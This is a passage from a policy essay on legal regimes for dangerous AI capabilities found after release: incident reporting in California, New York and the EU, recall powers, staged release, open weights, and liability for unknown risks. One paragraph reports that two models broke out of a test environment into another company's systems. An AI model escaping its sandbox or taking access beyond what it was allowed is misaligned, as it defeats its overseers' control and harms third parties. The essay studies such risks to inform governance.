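SB 53 has some effect before anyone gets hurt. It bars developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so repeating an old assurance after a discovery could break the law. It also protects employees responsible for safety who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. But a developer can comply with the ban on false statements by saying nothing, and the employee protections help only if an employee is willing to report the danger.

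New York uses the same four definitions. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's 72-hour reporting deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days. The 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so the developer can't wait for certainty. Both states require large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A new capability might appear in one of these summaries, but only if the developer had connected it with a catastrophe.

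In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. If lawyers can disagree about whether a break-in has to be reported, officials are even less likely to learn in time about a newly discovered capability that nobody has used.

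*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report dangerous capabilities and near misses. Governments, independent experts and other developers would receive the information, but developers would have to submit their own reports to see those of others. Sharing reports would help other companies look for the same capability in their models before a criminal did.

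A duty to report discoveries needs a threshold, since people find new model capabilities every day. One possible threshold is whether the discovery would have changed the decision to release the model. The reports would also need good protection, because a description of how a model breaks a cipher is useful to thieves. California already exempts incident reports from its public records law.

California may widen its rules soon. Recommendations published in November would broaden incident reporting and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi,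 2026) also concludes that the state must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

None of these reporting rules requires the developer to warn the people who could protect themselves. Anthropic's early warning to HAWK's designers was voluntary.

### Who can order a change

A company that signs the Code has promised to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if it no longer considers the risks acceptable. If the company doesn't do so, the European Commission can intervene. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself and require changes. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

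The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If a discovery were hard to reproduce, the unit would probably rely on the developer to do it, at least at first.

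California and New York can fine a company for failing to report, but neither state's law lets officials switch off a model. Until the new proposals become law, whether to switch off a model in those states is mostly up to the developer.

### Buying information with a staged release

In a staged release, the developer starts with a limited group of users and adds more as it learns how the model behaves. The developer gives up some early sales to get this information. The Code lists staged release among its examples of safeguards.

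Suppose a dangerous behaviour occurs once in a million uses. A trial of 100,000 uses has only about a 10% chance of producing it. A trial of two million uses has an 86% chance, and would produce it twice on average. If the developer instead released the model to everyone and it was used 50 million times in the first month, the behaviour would occur about 50 times. A trial can therefore prevent most of the harm, but only if it is large enough and the developer is willing to stop when the behaviour appears. Developers are less likely to stop if they have already announced a date for general release.

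To find a model's rare skills, the developer could pay some early users to attempt hard problems in their own fields. A cryptographer with two months and a large token budget would be more likely to discover that the model can break ciphers than a million people using it to draft emails.

Developers can also publish a model in stages. Over nine months in 2019, OpenAI released four versions of its language model GPT-2, from smallest to largest, and looked for misuse of each before publishing the next. Staged release works best for abilities that grow gradually with model size, and gives little warning of one that appears only in the largest version.

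### Hosted models and published weights

People use a *hosted* model by sending requests to the developer's computers, so the developer can filter the requests, change the model or turn it off. Some developers instead publish a model's *weights* (its parameters), which anyone can download and run independently.

Suppose that in March 2027 a researcher finds that a model can forge a type of digital signature used by payment companies. The model's developer has signed the Code.

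| Day | If the developer hosts the model | If the developer has published the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The researcher tells the developer. | The researcher tells the developer. |
| 1 | The developer confirms the finding, blocks similar requests and limits very long runs to vetted customers. | The developer confirms the finding and takes down its download page. Some 300,000 copies remain in use. |
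| 3 | It searches its records and finds two accounts that attempted forgeries. | It has no records of what people do with their copies. |
| 6 | It learns that one of the accounts stole €40 million from a payment company. | Police are investigating the theft, but nobody has connected it with the model. |
| 11 | Its five-day deadline for reporting the breach to the AI Office runs out. | No deadline has started, because the developer doesn't know that its model was involved. |
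| 20 | It completes its new risk assessment and updates its model report. | It does the same, but has few safeguards to add. |
| 42 | The researcher can normally publish. | The developer asks for more time, because anyone with a copy could use the details. |

The Code allows a longer delay in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. In either version, California and New York probably receive no report, because the loss is far below $1 billion and a human directed the attack.

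The Commission could order a recall in both cases, but for the published model this would only stop the developer from handing out more copies. The developer could release a safer version, and careful users might switch to it, but a thief would keep the old one. Training the model to refuse requests for forgeries would not help much either, since anyone with the weights can train it to comply again.

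Even for a hosted model, a recall has limits. It doesn't return the €40 million, and a thief who has saved the method for forging signatures may be able to use it without the model, just as anyone can now use the published attack on HAWK. The lasting remedy in both cases is for the payment companies to replace the signature scheme, which could take years. Switching off the hosted model gives them time by keeping the method from people who don't yet have it.

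One advantage of publishing a model's weights is that hidden capabilities might be found sooner, because more outside researchers can train and examine the model without asking permission. The experiments with hidden capabilities suggest that training helps a lot in finding them. A developer could get part of this benefit at less risk by hosting the model first, letting selected researchers train it, and publishing the weights only after serious discoveries have become less frequent.

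### Who pays for a danger nobody knew about

*Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) describes three legal routes to compensation. Under *fault-based liability*, the victim has to show that someone caused the harm intentionally or carelessly. Under *strict liability*, a person who carries out a dangerous activity pays if that danger leads to harm, however careful they were. Under *product liability*, the victim has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the producer was careless.

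Fault-based liability can apply to a developer that skipped an obvious test. American judges ask what a reasonable company would have done, even if its competitors all do less. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) gives the example of a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could save. The paper argues that voluntary guidance such as NIST's framework could help courts decide what is reasonable for AI. But if nobody could have imagined a capability, no reasonable developer would have done better, so the victim bears the loss.

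The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers earlier ones. Under the *development risk defence*, a producer can escape liability by proving that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

The word "objective" matters because a developer can't use the defence just by showing that it never looked for the capability. In 1997 the European Court of Justice held, in a case about the same defence in the older directive, that the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the producer knew or what was usual practice in its industry.

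It is unclear how this defence would apply to AI models. In 1930, nobody knew enough atmospheric chemistry to discover what CFCs would do to the ozone layer. But anyone with access to Mythos Preview could have discovered its skill at cryptanalysis by asking persistently enough. Courts have not yet had to choose between two meanings of "discoverable". If a capability is discoverable whenever a known method would have revealed it, the defence will nearly always fail, because the method is to type the right request. If someone must also have had a reason to make that request, the defence will often succeed.

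The revised directive also extends the period for which a producer has to show that the defect was undiscoverable. That period now lasts as long as the product is under the producer's control, which includes the time when the producer can supply updates. The developer of a hosted model therefore can't rely on its ignorance at release if scientists discover the danger a year later and the developer does nothing.

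Member states can exclude the defence. Under the 1985 directive, Finland and Luxembourg did so for all products, and Spain did so for food and medicines. The revised directive lets countries keep such rules. They can also introduce new ones, but only for specific categories of products and only if the rules are proportionate and in the public interest. A country could try to exclude the defence for the most capable AI models on these grounds.

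Excluding it would help only some victims. The directive compensates individuals for death, injury, and damage to property or data that they don't use exclusively for work, so the payment company that lost €40 million could not claim. An individual victim would still have to persuade a court that a model is defective because a criminal can misuse it, and people don't consider kitchen knives defective for that reason. The EU had planned a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but abandoned it in early 2025.

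### Strict liability and punitive damages

In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), workers had fallen ill from asbestos, and the companies argued that nobody could have known of the danger when they sold the products. The Supreme Court of New Jersey rejected this defence, which resembles the European one. It reasoned that companies could spread the cost of injuries through their prices, and that juries would struggle to decide what scientists could have known decades earlier. It also pointed out that scientific knowledge depends partly on how much an industry spends on safety research, so making companies pay for dangers they failed to discover gives them a reason to spend more.

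Two years later, in a case about a drug that discoloured children's teeth, the same court limited the *Beshada* ruling to its original circumstances. Most American courts now hold producers responsible only for dangers they could have known about.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that courts should apply strict liability to the development of certain advanced AI models, treating it as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. California, by contrast, gave up liability provisions in SB 53, according to Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025).

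Weil also proposes punitive damages, meaning payments on top of the victim's loss, for accidents that could easily have been much worse. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster that its developer could never pay for, and a one in ten chance that the same fault first causes a small accident. The expected harm from the disaster is $1 billion. If a court charges the developer $10 billion after the small accident, the developer's expected payment is also $1 billion.

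American law makes Weil's method difficult to apply. Courts usually award punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and a developer that honestly didn't know about a capability showed neither. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the victim's compensation. If the small accident did $10 million of damage, Weil's method would set punitive damages at a thousand times that amount. A danger that causes no smaller accident before the disaster would never lead to a payment.

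### Whether liability makes developers search

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new model has a hidden danger that will cause $2 billion of harm. A search with existing methods costs $20 million and finds half of such dangers. For another $15 million, the developer could invent better methods that raise the share to 80%. Fixing a danger before release costs $100 million. These are the developer's expected total costs, in millions of dollars:

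| Who pays for a danger found too late | No search | Existing methods | New methods as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, but only if it knew of the danger | 0 | 22.5 | 39 |
| The developer, unless existing methods could not have found it | 50 | 22.5 | 39 |
| The developer, always | 100 | 72.5 | 59 |

If the developer pays only for dangers it knew about, its cheapest choice is not to look for others. The second row, a generous reading of the EU's defence, requires the developer to use every existing method of finding dangers but gives it no reason to invent better ones. Only strict liability makes new methods worth their cost, as the New Jersey court argued. This difference matters most for capabilities nobody imagined, because new methods might also find dangers that no list includes.

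Another advantage of strict liability is that discovering a danger doesn't increase what the developer owes, since it has to pay for the harm whether or not it knew. Under a rule that depends on knowledge, a developer has the same reason not to investigate as a chemical company, whose duty to update its registration begins only when it learns of a new hazard.

This all assumes that victims can prove their case. If only one in five succeeds, the developer's expected cost under strict liability falls to $20 million without a search, compared with $32.5 million if it searches with existing methods, so it stops searching. Proof is likely to be hard. Fernández Llorca and colleagues expect the opacity and unpredictability of AI to make it difficult to show what caused an injury, even for an expert with access to the training data and logs. The revised EU directive helps by letting courts order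 companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. But if a thief used a downloaded copy of a model, there may be no log to disclose, and nobody may know which model the thief used.

### Harms too large to compensate

A company can't pay more in damages than it is worth. Suppose a developer worth $200 billion has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $200 million. It would refuse to spend $500 million on a search that removed the danger, although everyone else would be better off if it did. If a disaster killed most people, there would be no courts to enforce the company's liability at all.

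Nuclear power has a similar problem. The American Price-Anderson Act of 1957 speeds up compensation but caps the industry's liability at the insurance available to it, now roughly $16 billion. The Fukushima disaster in Japan caused well over $100 billion in damage. Kierans and colleagues note that a cap on liability does not limit the harm. The cap may also weaken the operator's reason to prevent accidents whose damage would exceed it.

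Compulsory insurance would at least make someone with money at stake examine the model before release. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) reports that insurers have begun to cover losses from chatbots' false statements. Insurers can identify the victims of such statements and estimate their losses. They have no past claims for a capability nobody has imagined, so they would probably exclude it or set a low limit on cover.

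Tran considers shared funds as another way to compensate victims, drawing on the schemes for nuclear accidents and vaccine injuries. The state often pays when private money runs out. People may accept that for vaccines, which protect everyone, but Tran questions whether the public should underwrite private AI companies. A fund also spreads the cost of one developer's mistake across its competitors. If they all contribute the same amount, a developer that barely tests its models pays as much as one that searches for months. The fund could charge less to developers that search thoroughly, but someone would have to judge how thorough each search was before any disaster happened.
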